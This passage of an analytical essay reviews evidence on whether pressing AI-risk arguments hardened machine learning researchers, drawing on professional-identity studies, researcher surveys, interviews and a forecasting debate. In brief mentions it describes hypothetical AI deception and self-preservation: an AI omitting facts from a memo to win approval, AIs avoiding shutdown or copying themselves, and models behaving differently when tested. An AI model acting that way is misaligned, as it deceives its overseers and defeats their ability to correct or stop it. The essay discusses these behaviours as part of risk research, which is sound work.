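Evidence on how people respond to a threat to their whole profession is harder to find, because experimenters can't randomly assign people to careers. In *Science or Science Fiction?*, Lefsrud and Meyer (2012) surveyed 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the center of Canada's oil industry. They asked about climate change and the rules that might limit it, and studied how respondents described the issue and presented themselves as experts on it.

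Lefsrud and Meyer identified five positions within the profession, including one that treats the change in climate as natural. The University of Alberta's *Survey reveals fault lines in climate change debate* (2013), a summary for the public, reports that some respondents used their education to claim expertise on the climate while attacking the credibility of people who disagreed, even within their own profession. This is source derogation between colleagues, and it suggests that professionals may not trust a warning even when it comes from one of their own.

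A single survey can't show what caused these views. Engineers who doubted the danger may have been more willing to take jobs in oil, or working in oil may have made them doubt it. They may also have picked up the views of their neighbors, many of whom depend on the industry. Comparing engineers' views before and after they entered or left the industry would help separate these explanations, though people who change jobs are not a random sample.

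In *Risk Management Approach Could Motivate Climate Change Action* (2013), Lefsrud and Meyer suggest that advocates might make more progress, with less frustration, by building agreement on preparing for strict regulation, which avoids the dispute about what causes climate change. An engineer who thinks the climate is changing naturally can still see that a sudden new law would be expensive for her company. Companies might therefore act differently even if their engineers' beliefs about the climate stay the same.

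Video game players make a useful comparison with professionals because many care about their group without earning a living from it. In three studies, Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (*Gamers against science*, 2014) found that people who identified strongly as gamers had a lower opinion of research that reported harm from violent games. Two of the studies showed that this was not merely because the research conflicted with the players' existing attitudes or taste in games. In one study, people who identified strongly as gamers also extended their criticism from a single paper to the whole field. Gollwitzer (*Selective Search for and Evaluation of Research*, 2014) adds that they thought less of the researchers too.

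In later experiments by Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), reported in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, strongly identified gamers were especially likely to post online comments discrediting the threatening findings. Anyone who judged gamers' opinions from such comments would therefore have heard mainly from the most committed gamers.

These studies provide some of the better evidence that group identity matters apart from prior belief. But identifying as a gamer, like political identity, may partly reflect prior beliefs that the studies didn't measure. People who call themselves gamers also tend to know more about games, and may notice real flaws in the research. Their doubts had some basis. *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that in 2020 the American Psychological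 Association stated that there was "insufficient scientific evidence" that violent games cause violent behavior. Violent behavior is a more serious outcome than the aggression measured in many experiments, so this statement doesn't prove the researchers wrong. But it does mean that a low opinion of their work is not in itself a sign of bias, let alone of a backfire.

### Television weathercasters

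American television weathercasters, as a group, became less skeptical of climate change during the 2010s. In 2010, a survey led by researchers at George Mason University found that only a little over half of them thought global warming was happening, and fewer than a third thought human activity was the main cause. By 2017, about 95% told the same research group that the climate was changing, and roughly half attributed the change of the past 50 years mostly or entirely to human activity.

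Weathercasters' earlier skepticism may have come partly from their training. They know from daily experience that forecasts become unreliable after a week or two, so a projection for the year 2100 can sound absurd. But climate models predict long-term averages, which are easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day. If this misled them, their expertise made them worse judges of a related question, because a lesson that was correct for weather forecasts did not apply to climate projections.

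Outreach to weathercasters took very different forms. In 2006 Heidi Cullen, a climate scientist at the Weather Channel, suggested that the American Meteorological Society withhold its seal of approval from weathercasters who could not explain the basic science of climate change. Many people responded angrily. In 2010 the nonprofit Climate Central, George Mason University and other partners started Climate Matters, a program that gave weathercasters free graphics and data about the climate in their own cities. It began with one station in South Carolina and eventually reached hundreds of weathercasters.

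The surveys can't establish that the threat failed or that the help succeeded. They had no control group, and joining the program was voluntary, so weathercasters who already accepted the science were probably more likely to sign up. Over the same years, record temperatures made the news, some older weathercasters retired, and climate scientists published more evidence. The surveys also exaggerate the change, because the 2010 question asked about "global warming", while the later one asked about "climate change" in a sense that included natural change, which a skeptic could accept more easily. The rise in the share who blamed human activity, from under a third to about half, is a better measure of the change, although the wording of that question changed too.

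Climate Matters deserves more credit for what weathercasters did than for what they believed. They broadcast graphics the program had made, which a busy weathercaster would have had trouble producing alone. The later surveys show that Cullen's suggestion did not permanently turn the profession against climate science. It may still have slowed the change in weathercasters' views, but nobody knows how quickly they would have changed their minds without it.

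## How machine learning researchers have responded to AI risk arguments

Studies of judges, psychologists and oil engineers give only indirect evidence about the people advocates want to persuade, but a few studies have questioned machine learning researchers themselves. Most of those researchers support work on safety, but they disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, and many know little of the literature on it. It is much harder to tell whether arguments have changed their minds in either direction, because only one of the studies compared researchers who had read a warning with researchers who had not, and it was small.

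### Support for safety research

In the fall of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2022) invited 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take a survey. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they report that 68% of the 524 respondents thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it did, compared with 49% in a similar survey in 2016.

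The 2019 survey defined AI safety broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so a researcher who thinks talk of extinction is absurd could easily support it. The definition had also changed since 2016, so part of the 19-point rise may come from the wording. Some respondents took part in both surveys, and comparing their two answers would be more informative than comparing the totals, though the new definition would still affect the comparison. The figures are now old, but they show that most respondents were not hostile to safety work before the loudest public disputes about AI risk.

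Field's more recent survey of AI experts asked a question closer to what advocates care about. In it, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention even if people exaggerate it. Field also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%.

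People who answer surveys about AI risk may be more interested in it than people who don't, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part. Even so, the survey results make it unlikely that openly contemptuous researchers are typical.

The surveys can't isolate the effect of outreach. Support for safety research could have risen because of the arguments, because of progress in AI, or despite advocates who annoyed people.

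### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or well.)

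Experts who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −.23) or that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (−.30). Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, outreach should mostly help, since it would introduce skeptics to that research.

The correlations are weak, however. A correlation of −.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was almost unrelated to whether experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe (.09).

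The direction of causation is also unknown. Reading about safety may make people worried, or worried people may seek out things to read. The correlation fits a backfire effect as well as it fits Field's explanation, because researchers put off by advocates may avoid the subject. If an advocate insulted a researcher in 2017 and she has refused to read about safety since, she would appear in Field's data as unfamiliar and unconcerned, just like a colleague who had never met an advocate.

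A simpler explanation may account for most of it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and they naturally know the safety literature. On a five-point scale, they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated about 1.7 points less than academics did. Suppose they were also 2 points more familiar with instrumental convergence, and the answers to both questions had a standard deviation of about 1.2. This small group alone would then produce a correlation of about

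0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) / (1.2 × 1.2) ≈ −.19

even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. The 2 points are a guess, but they show how easily a handful of specialists could create most of the −.23. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would be a quick check.

The data are weak evidence against one crude version of the backfire claim, that hearing the arguments usually hardens people against them. If it did, we might expect the experts who knew the arguments best to be the most dismissive, and they were not. But experts who hated the arguments may have stopped engaging before they knew them well.

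### What researchers like to read

Knowing which arguments researchers find convincing would help advocates choose what to send them. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes a pilot study run with Collin Burns. About 28 randomly selected authors from leading conferences each went through eight short introductions to AI safety. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

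Participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. Their favorite was "More is Different for AI", a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt. The least popular were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

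The pilot measured whether people liked and agreed with what they read, not whether it changed their minds, so its results don't establish that Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces, which some advocates had thought highly of, put researchers off. A researcher can enjoy an essay without changing her opinion, or dislike one because it worries her. The pilot also had no control group, and the same people read all eight pieces in a set order, so their reaction to one could have affected their ratings of the next.

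Several people who discussed the results online also objected that researchers may simply have given higher ratings to pieces that made weaker claims. Steinhardt's posts contain little about alignment and no explicit claim about existential risk, while the two least popular pieces were among the most direct about it. If so, an article unrelated to AI risk might have received the highest rating.

A talk by Gates came second, which fits poorly with this objection because the talk was entirely about alignment and the risks of advanced AI. It described what other machine learning researchers had said about those risks, which may have made it more interesting to this audience. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and would pay them, though Gates saw no sign that this made them polite, and they criticized the other pieces freely.

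Another commenter suspected that the authors' standing mattered more than the writing, and proposed swapping the names on the pieces. Names swayed the economists in Javdani and Chang's experiment and may sway machine learning researchers too, but the pilot can't distinguish a preference for technical evidence from a preference for famous colleagues. Its ranking is still a reasonable guide to what a busy researcher will finish reading, but it is almost no help in judging whether a particular essay made researchers more hostile.

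### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates had already tried a more personal approach, interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and the other five were recommended.

Gates gave the researchers two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Gates gave the example of an AI that runs a company and leaves inconvenient facts out of a memo so that humans will approve its plans.

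For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers called it valid at some point. The objections were mostly about engineering. Researchers said that developers would solve these problems as part of their normal work, that testing would catch failures before release, or that nobody would give an AI such a badly chosen goal. Some said perfect alignment is unnecessary, since humans aren't perfectly aligned with each other. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. About a fifth thought AI as general as human intelligence would never arrive, which would make the rest of the argument irrelevant.

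Forty people never called the first argument valid. Reactance probably does not explain most of these rejections, since the conversation in which they heard the argument required little of them. Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out, because an objection about testing can be a sincere technical judgment, a convenient excuse or both.

Many of the interviewees also seem not to have had settled views. During their interviews, 55 people called the first argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, but only 95 gave any answer. At least 18 must therefore have said both. Opinions this unsettled can easily produce the false backfires described earlier. (The counts are approximate, since one person categorized most of the answers and nobody systematically checked them.)

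Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. The question about beliefs did not ask which way they had moved, so a researcher who came away finding the case for AI risk weaker than before could also have answered yes.

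This possibility matters because the people who had rejected the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect. Of those who had called it valid, 45% reported one, while the figure for everyone else works out at about 60%. The skeptics may have become more open to the argument, found it an interesting puzzle or grown surer that it was wrong. Asking in the email whether they were now more or less concerned would have helped show which.

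Stated interest was a poor guide to action. None of the 12 researchers who reported doing something new had said in the interview that they might work on alignment; they had either said no or given no answer. Of the 47 who had accepted the first argument, 19% reported a new action, compared with about 9% of the rest. Acceptance may have led to action, or people already inclined to act may have found the argument easier to accept.

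The high reply rate is weak evidence against lasting anger at the messenger, since people who felt insulted would probably have ignored the email. But the interviews may have missed some irritation. To avoid frustrating people, Gates tended not to ask those who rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed annoyed whether they had changed their minds. Of the 58 people whose answers to that question Gates recorded, 24 said they had changed their minds, but those left out included some of the people most likely to have become more opposed to the arguments.

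In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), an account of the first 11 interviews to become public, Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how openly people discuss their beliefs. Gates also suspects that it helped to be friendly, to know the subject and to seem partly an insider. That is plausible, but Gates conducted every interview, so there was no comparison with an interviewer who lacked these qualities.

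### Two months of structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has tried to bring together people who are worried about AI and people who are not. Its first attempt was a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants had an incentive to persuade one another as well as to be accurate. By the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

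Critics objected that participants had not argued enough, or that the experts included too few people who could make the case for AI risk well. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran a smaller, more intense debate between 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and met one-on-one with someone from the other side every two weeks. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

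The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
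| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

(One more skeptic raised an estimate only to correct a typo.)

The medians moved slightly closer together. The skeptics' median odds rose by about a fifth, while the concerned group's fell by a quarter. In percentage points, nearly all the movement was on the concerned side, but odds give a fairer comparison because someone who starts at 0.1% has almost no room to move down and would have to change her view enormously to move up by 5 points.

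Four skeptics ended up further from the other side, which was the closest thing to hardening. They also pulled the skeptics' average estimate down even though the median rose. But the debate had no control group, so these four might have revised their estimates anyway. None of the concerned participants became more worried after weeks of arguing with the skeptics.

The same caution applies to the changes that look like persuasion. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the debate, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was why. Another said they better understood how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which could have come from the debate.

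Anger doesn't seem to have been a major problem either. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative.

Both groups summarized the opposing arguments well when the institute asked them to, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. They disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned participants were more willing to accept alarming conclusions from such arguments. Skeptics said they would take demonstrations more seriously, such as an outside evaluator finding that an AI could copy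 itself and avoid being shut down.

Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Some skeptics considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe this century high. An advocate who heard only the skeptics' estimates for 2100 could wrongly conclude that they thought AI was harmless.

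The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of the project that both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Identity-protective cognition would predict this, since it is safer to change one's mind along with one's group. But the institute thinks it more likely that participants trusted their peers' judgment and would assume those peers had learned something important. Both explanations suggest that persuading one respected skeptic could influence others.

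The debate is good evidence that people can argue about AI risk for two months without becoming much more entrenched. It is weaker evidence about machine learning researchers, because nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and only two were experts in a relevant field. Most of them could have accepted the other side's case without questioning their life's work. The organizers also looked for collaborative people and paid them. Their position was very different from that of a researcher who hears at a conference that his job endangers humanity.

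### A small randomized comparison

Field's survey is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned what people read. Each participant got either one of three warnings or the magazine article used as a baseline. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the last part of the survey, which came after the reading, so about 22 of them had read each text if they were evenly divided.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts produced similar responses. Readers rated the excerpt by Stuart Russell the most plausible and convincing. The essay it came from had ranked in the middle in Gates's pilot.

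The experiment can't support Field's description of the lack of movement as "resistance to perspective change", or the suggestion that people may have been defensive. Even with the three warnings combined, the margin of error is several times the size of a typical persuasive effect, so the experiment could have missed either a typical persuasive effect or a backfire of the same size.

The 24 dropouts make the result even harder to interpret. Some may have run out of time, but others may have quit because the reading annoyed them, and the final ratings would not include their reaction. If more people had left after reading a warning than after reading the magazine article, that would suggest the warnings did harm, though with so few participants only a very large difference would be convincing.

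Some of those who stayed were irritated. When asked what was most implausible or problematic about their reading, one wrote that its extrapolation "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking" as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. Another complained that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows trends can't predict the future. Even so, the average ratings moved slightly toward concern.

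## Testing the claim that pressing arguments hardened AI researchers

The hardening claim depends on four premises:

1. Pressing an argument can move people away from its conclusion, or turn them against the person making it.
2. Arguments about AI risk threaten researchers' freedom to choose or their professional identity.
3. Experts resist when they feel threatened in this way, even on questions in their own field.
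4. This resistance, rather than something else, explains the opposition that advocates have met.

The claim requires all four premises to be true, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim has only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). There is good evidence for the premise that pressing an argument can annoy people, but hardly any for the premise that this is why researchers disagree with advocates.

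### Pushing people away

The best evidence for the first premise is Velez and Liu's finding that hostile paragraphs made people more willing to make sacrifices for the views those paragraphs attacked. In the meta-analyses of reactance, forceful wording also made people angrier and was linked to slightly weaker persuasion. The best objection is that these results are exceptions, since in most experiments even opponents moved a little toward the message.

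Since the premise says only that pressing an argument *can* do harm, it survives the objection. But outreach as a whole could still help. Suppose a civil message raises concern by *a*, a hostile one lowers it by *b*, and the effects simply add up. Outreach then does more harm than good only if the hostile share of messages is greater than

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a civil message adds 0.1 standard deviations and a hostile one subtracts 0.2, the combined effect is negative when more than a third of the messages are hostile. Nobody has counted how many of the messages that reach researchers are hostile. The count would have to cover what they read, since a researcher may see the same furious post five times and never open a careful paper.

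### Threats to freedom and identity

A demand to quit or stop plainly touches a researcher's freedom, but it is less obvious whether the argument alone threatens her identity. Bengio gives the best first-hand account of a threat to identity in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He wrote that the subject is emotionally hard for people who have built a career and an identity around doing something good for society. For him, accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his own work. Years earlier, he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping AI under human control and understood its arguments "intellectually", but he still thought AI research was on a good course.

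The same account also contains an ordinary explanation, which is that Bengio then thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he later revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He changed his mind as chatbots improved. If the threat to his identity had been the main obstacle, better chatbots should have made him more resistant, because they made his work look more dangerous.

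Many researchers don't think the argument is about their work. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce it. For some people, believing that AGI is far away may be a defense against feeling threatened. But if both alarm and calm count as signs of feeling threatened, no survey could show that a researcher doesn't feel that way.

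Few of Field's respondents seemed to regard safety work as an attack on their discipline. Only 17% agreed that it often slows progress and wastes time. Industry respondents rejected the statement at least as firmly as academics, with average agreement of 1.86 out of 5 compared with 2.29. This is only weak evidence of how they would react to a demand to halt development, because safety research is easier to support.

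The identity-protection explanation also requires that dismissing the risk be a sign of belonging to the group. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A researcher who admits to being worried therefore has many peers in the field who share her concern, though perhaps not in her own laboratory.

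The claim that pressing arguments hardened AI researchers is plausible for demands to resign or stop, and for researchers who already half suspect that their work is dangerous, but it describes outreach in general poorly.

### Whether AI forecasting is a trained skill

The judges studied by Kahan and colleagues ignored political cues in legal cases but still divided along political lines on climate change. A machine learning researcher's training should help protect her judgment about AI catastrophe if forecasting one draws on her professional expertise, as interpreting a statute does for a judge. If the question falls outside that expertise, as climate change does for judges, she is as prone to identity-protective reasoning as anyone else.

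She arguably has the right training. Machine learning researchers predict how systems will behave and then find out whether they were right, often within days. They have seen models exploit badly chosen goals and score well on a test without having the ability it was meant to measure. They are also practiced at noticing when someone concludes too much from a graph. Much of the argument about catastrophe depends on technical questions of this kind, such as whether developers can detect a model that hides what it is doing. An outsider may find a warning persuasive because they don't know what is wrong with it.

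Bengio argues the opposite. He writes that AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments before they draw conclusions, but nobody has experience of machines more intellectually capable than people. Forecasting what such machines would do means reasoning beyond the available data, which he thinks is closer to the work of social scientists. He compares the researchers who disagree to models that fit the same data but give very different answers outside the range of that data.

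His history supports him, since he says that ChatGPT's mastery of language completely surprised him and many others. Leading experts had therefore misjudged progress even in their own field. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what companies and governments will do, which a degree in machine learning doesn't cover. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with good forecasting records, presumably because the organizers don't think any one group has all the relevant skills.

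Expertise may not settle how to act on a forecast either. Bengio recalls that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed in 1939 about how to respond to the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions, a disagreement that more skill at physics would not have resolved.

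Both sides are probably right about different parts of the question. The table sorts four parts by how a researcher could learn from her mistakes. Kahan and colleagues think this kind of learning produces good professional judgment.

| Question | When she learns whether she was right | What the study of judges suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it? | Within days or weeks | Protection |
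| Can current methods produce AGI? | Over years, with partial evidence along the way | Some protection |
| Would a company release a system it could not control? | Occasionally, but her training does not cover it | Exposure |
| Would losing control of AI lead to extinction? | Too late to learn anything | Exposure |

If training protects researchers, those with a lot to lose and those with little to lose should mostly agree on the first question and divide on the last. Field's data come closest to testing this, with a question about whether existing methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers gave this an average of 3.57 out of 5, academics 2.40 and industry respondents 2.29. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and they may have chosen their jobs because they expected AGI. It is also unclear what identity protection predicts here, because professional pride should raise industry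 researchers' ratings of their own methods and a wish to dismiss the danger should lower them.

Even a clear answer about training would not settle the third premise, because the judges faced political cues rather than a threat to their profession. Being susceptible to bias doesn't imply hardening either, since members of the public have no special protection against bias on political questions and still usually move toward the evidence. Velez and Liu cite a 2023 study in which persuasive messages worked nearly as well when people learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message. It is therefore plausible that threatened experts judge evidence about catastrophe unfairly, but there is little reason to expect them to move away from it.

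### Other explanations for the opposition

Advocates have met opposition, but there is little sign that it has grown across the field. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, 72% of researchers said safety research should have more priority, compared with 68% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, though the samples differ. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Concern might have risen faster with gentler outreach, so these reports don't rule out hardening. But they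 leave less opposition to explain, and there are at least five other possible explanations for it.

One alternative explanation is that researchers thought the arguments were weak. When Field asked what was most implausible or problematic about the readings, one expert complained that they offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Respondents who doubted that existing methods can produce AGI were also more likely to think AGI too distant to worry about (a correlation of −.31). We would expect this pattern from people who reason from one belief to another, but people making excuses would also try to be consistent.

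Researchers may instead distrust the source. Some commentators think AI companies warn about extinction to make their products look powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win regulations that keep out competitors. Alexander thinks these explanations are clearly false. He points out that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. But even an unfounded suspicion can lead a researcher to ignore a good argument.

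Suspicions of financial interest are hard to confirm. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that concerns "informed by science fiction" could draw attention away from real harms. His company stood to lose from strict rules, but Field's mostly academic respondents raised similar objections, so he may just have been giving his opinion. In Field's survey, 36% of industry respondents (only about five people) wanted developers to build more powerful systems as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. Alexander also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Money evidently doesn't determine everyone's opinion, but people like Kokotajlo may be rare.

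Lack of exposure to the arguments was a good explanation when most of Field's experts did not know the basic concepts. It has become less convincing since September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of catastrophe. Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the ensuing discussion of extinction spread much further than anyone had expected. He thinks some of the most extreme opinions about risk reached the public because fear is a simple story. Many researchers may therefore have often heard that AI could cause extinction while hearing almost none of the reasoning behind that claim.

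Finally, opponents may have become louder without changing their minds. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of Twitter attacks on people who warn about AI. The attacks followed the same resignation, and Johnston reports that industry insiders and political groups promoted them. Such attacks can increase while opposition shrinks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers dismiss the risk, and ten of them say so online. After a public quarrel, only 180 dismiss it, but 50 of them post about it. An advocate would see five times as many hostile researchers online, even though the arguments had persuaded a tenth of the skeptics.

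The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Private belief after a message | Public statements | Tone | Messenger | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Less concern than without the message | More opposed, like private belief | Commands and accusations do the most harm | Outsiders do more harm than respected insiders | Opposition grows with pressure |
| Weak arguments | Little change, or less concern if the case is worse than expected | Match private belief | Matters little | Matters little once readers have checked the argument | Opposition falls if the evidence improves |
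| Distrust of the source | Little change | Attacks on motives | Matters if it makes the source seem less honest | Matters a great deal | Opposition lasts until a trusted source makes the case |
| Financial interest | Little change, or concern kept private | Less concerned than private belief | Matters little | Matters little | Opinions shift when jobs or shares change |
| Lack of exposure | More concern | Few, and often vague | Matters if it stops people reading | Matters if it gets people to read | Opposition falls as the arguments spread |
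| Louder opponents | No change | More frequent and harsher | Hostile messages draw more replies | Famous people draw more replies | Opposition peaks after public quarrels |

The explanations can all be partly true, even of one person. An engineer with valuable shares may find an argument weak, distrust its author and enjoy saying so in public. The private belief column is the most useful for testing the hardening claim, because only hardening and a disappointing argument predict a fall in concern. Tone helps distinguish those two, since a disappointing argument should reduce concern by about the same amount however politely someone makes it.

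Almost none of the evidence measures private belief before and after a message and includes a control group, so the fourth premise is the weakest. Hardening may well explain the behavior of some prominent critics, who could have influence out of proportion to their number, but there is no good evidence that it explains opposition across the field.

### Predictions for the three versions

The civil, command and accusation versions of the two-page argument described earlier test the claim more specifically. Experiments on other topics allow rough guesses about how each version would affect a researcher who trains large language models, compared with reading an unrelated article.

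| Version | Concern about AI risk | Anger | Opinion of the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil evidence | About +0.1 standard deviations | Little | About the same |
| Command | About 0 | About 0.4 standard deviations more than after the civil version | Worse |
| Accusation | Between −0.1 and +0.1 | At least as much as after the command | Much worse |

The +0.1 is the typical effect of a persuasive message in Coppock's work. The guess for the command is that effect minus the rough loss from forceful wording, which was also about 0.1. The figure for anger comes from the average correlation of .21 between forceful wording and anger, which equals about 0.43 standard deviations if half the readers see each version.

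The effect of the accusation is the hardest to predict, because no experiment has tested telling professionals that they are knowingly endangering everyone for money. Unlike the command, the accusation makes a claim about what a researcher privately believes, which is the one claim in the text she can check perfectly. If she doesn't believe her work is dangerous, she knows the author is confidently wrong about her, and she may reasonably trust the rest of the text less, even if her pride isn't hurt. An accusation could therefore reduce concern among researchers who are sincerely unconvinced, while doing little harm among those who secretly agree with it.

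If these guesses are right, the difference in anger between the civil version and the command would be about four times the difference in concern. An advocate who sent out all three versions would get angry replies to the command and conclude that it had hardened people, although its readers were on average no less worried than if they had read nothing.

### Bengio's call to leave AI companies

On October 8, 2026, Bengio published his appeal to safety-minded staff at the companies building the most advanced AI systems. Nobody has measured its effect, so we can only use the theories to predict it. The appeal doesn't fit neatly into any of the three versions.

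Much of it resembles the civil version. He says he isn't judging people who stay and that they have real reasons to, such as access to information and resources. He asks readers to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort. He mostly criticizes chief executives, who he says have talked about the danger without doing enough about it. But he also tells readers that if they truly prioritize safety, it is time to leave. This is a conditional demand, and it implicitly accuses those who stay of not truly prioritizing safety.

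Reactance theory therefore predicts some anger, but less than a flat order would cause, because Bengio leaves the decision to the reader and offers an alternative. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to build AI that will not deceive people and will respect their safety instructions. LawZero was hiring, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Schumpe and Leander recommend offering this kind of substitute, but it will reassure only those who think they could get such a job.

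Identity-protective cognition predicts a better reception for Bengio than for most messengers, because he helped invent the methods his readers use and admits that he once explained away the danger himself. A suspicious reader might notice that he is also recruiting for his own organization. People who joined a company's safety team because they were worried might resent the letter's implied accusation more than colleagues who never claimed to put safety first, since their professional identity depends on taking safety seriously.

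Bengio's letter will probably change few of these people's beliefs about risk, because they were already worried. It asks them to leave, but resignations are a poor measure of its effect. Safety staff were leaving before it came out. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains a departure in late August, and Coxon resigned in September. Just days before the letter, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also quit. Any further resignations in November might have happened without the letter, and if there were none, its readers might still be looking for other jobs.

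People can also reject the letter's advice for reasons unrelated to feeling threatened. Three weeks later, Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* that not all safety-minded employees should quit. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He prefers a global pause, but thinks that if governments fail to agree on one, survival may depend on the more careful companies having good safety teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously help, and that reasonable versions of the strategy would probably help even without a pause. Both writers take the danger seriously, and an employee who reads Bengio and stays may simply agree with Alexander.

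If the letter works, it could even produce a false backfire. Suppose a company has 500 employees, of whom 100 rate their concern at 6 on a seven-point scale and 400 rate theirs at 3. The average is 3.6. If Bengio persuades 40 of the worried employees to leave, the average among those who remain is

(60 × 6 + 400 × 3) / 460 ≈ 3.4

Surveys of the company's staff before and after the letter would show concern falling, even though nobody had become less concerned. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to keep surveying the same people after they changed jobs.

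### The missing experiment

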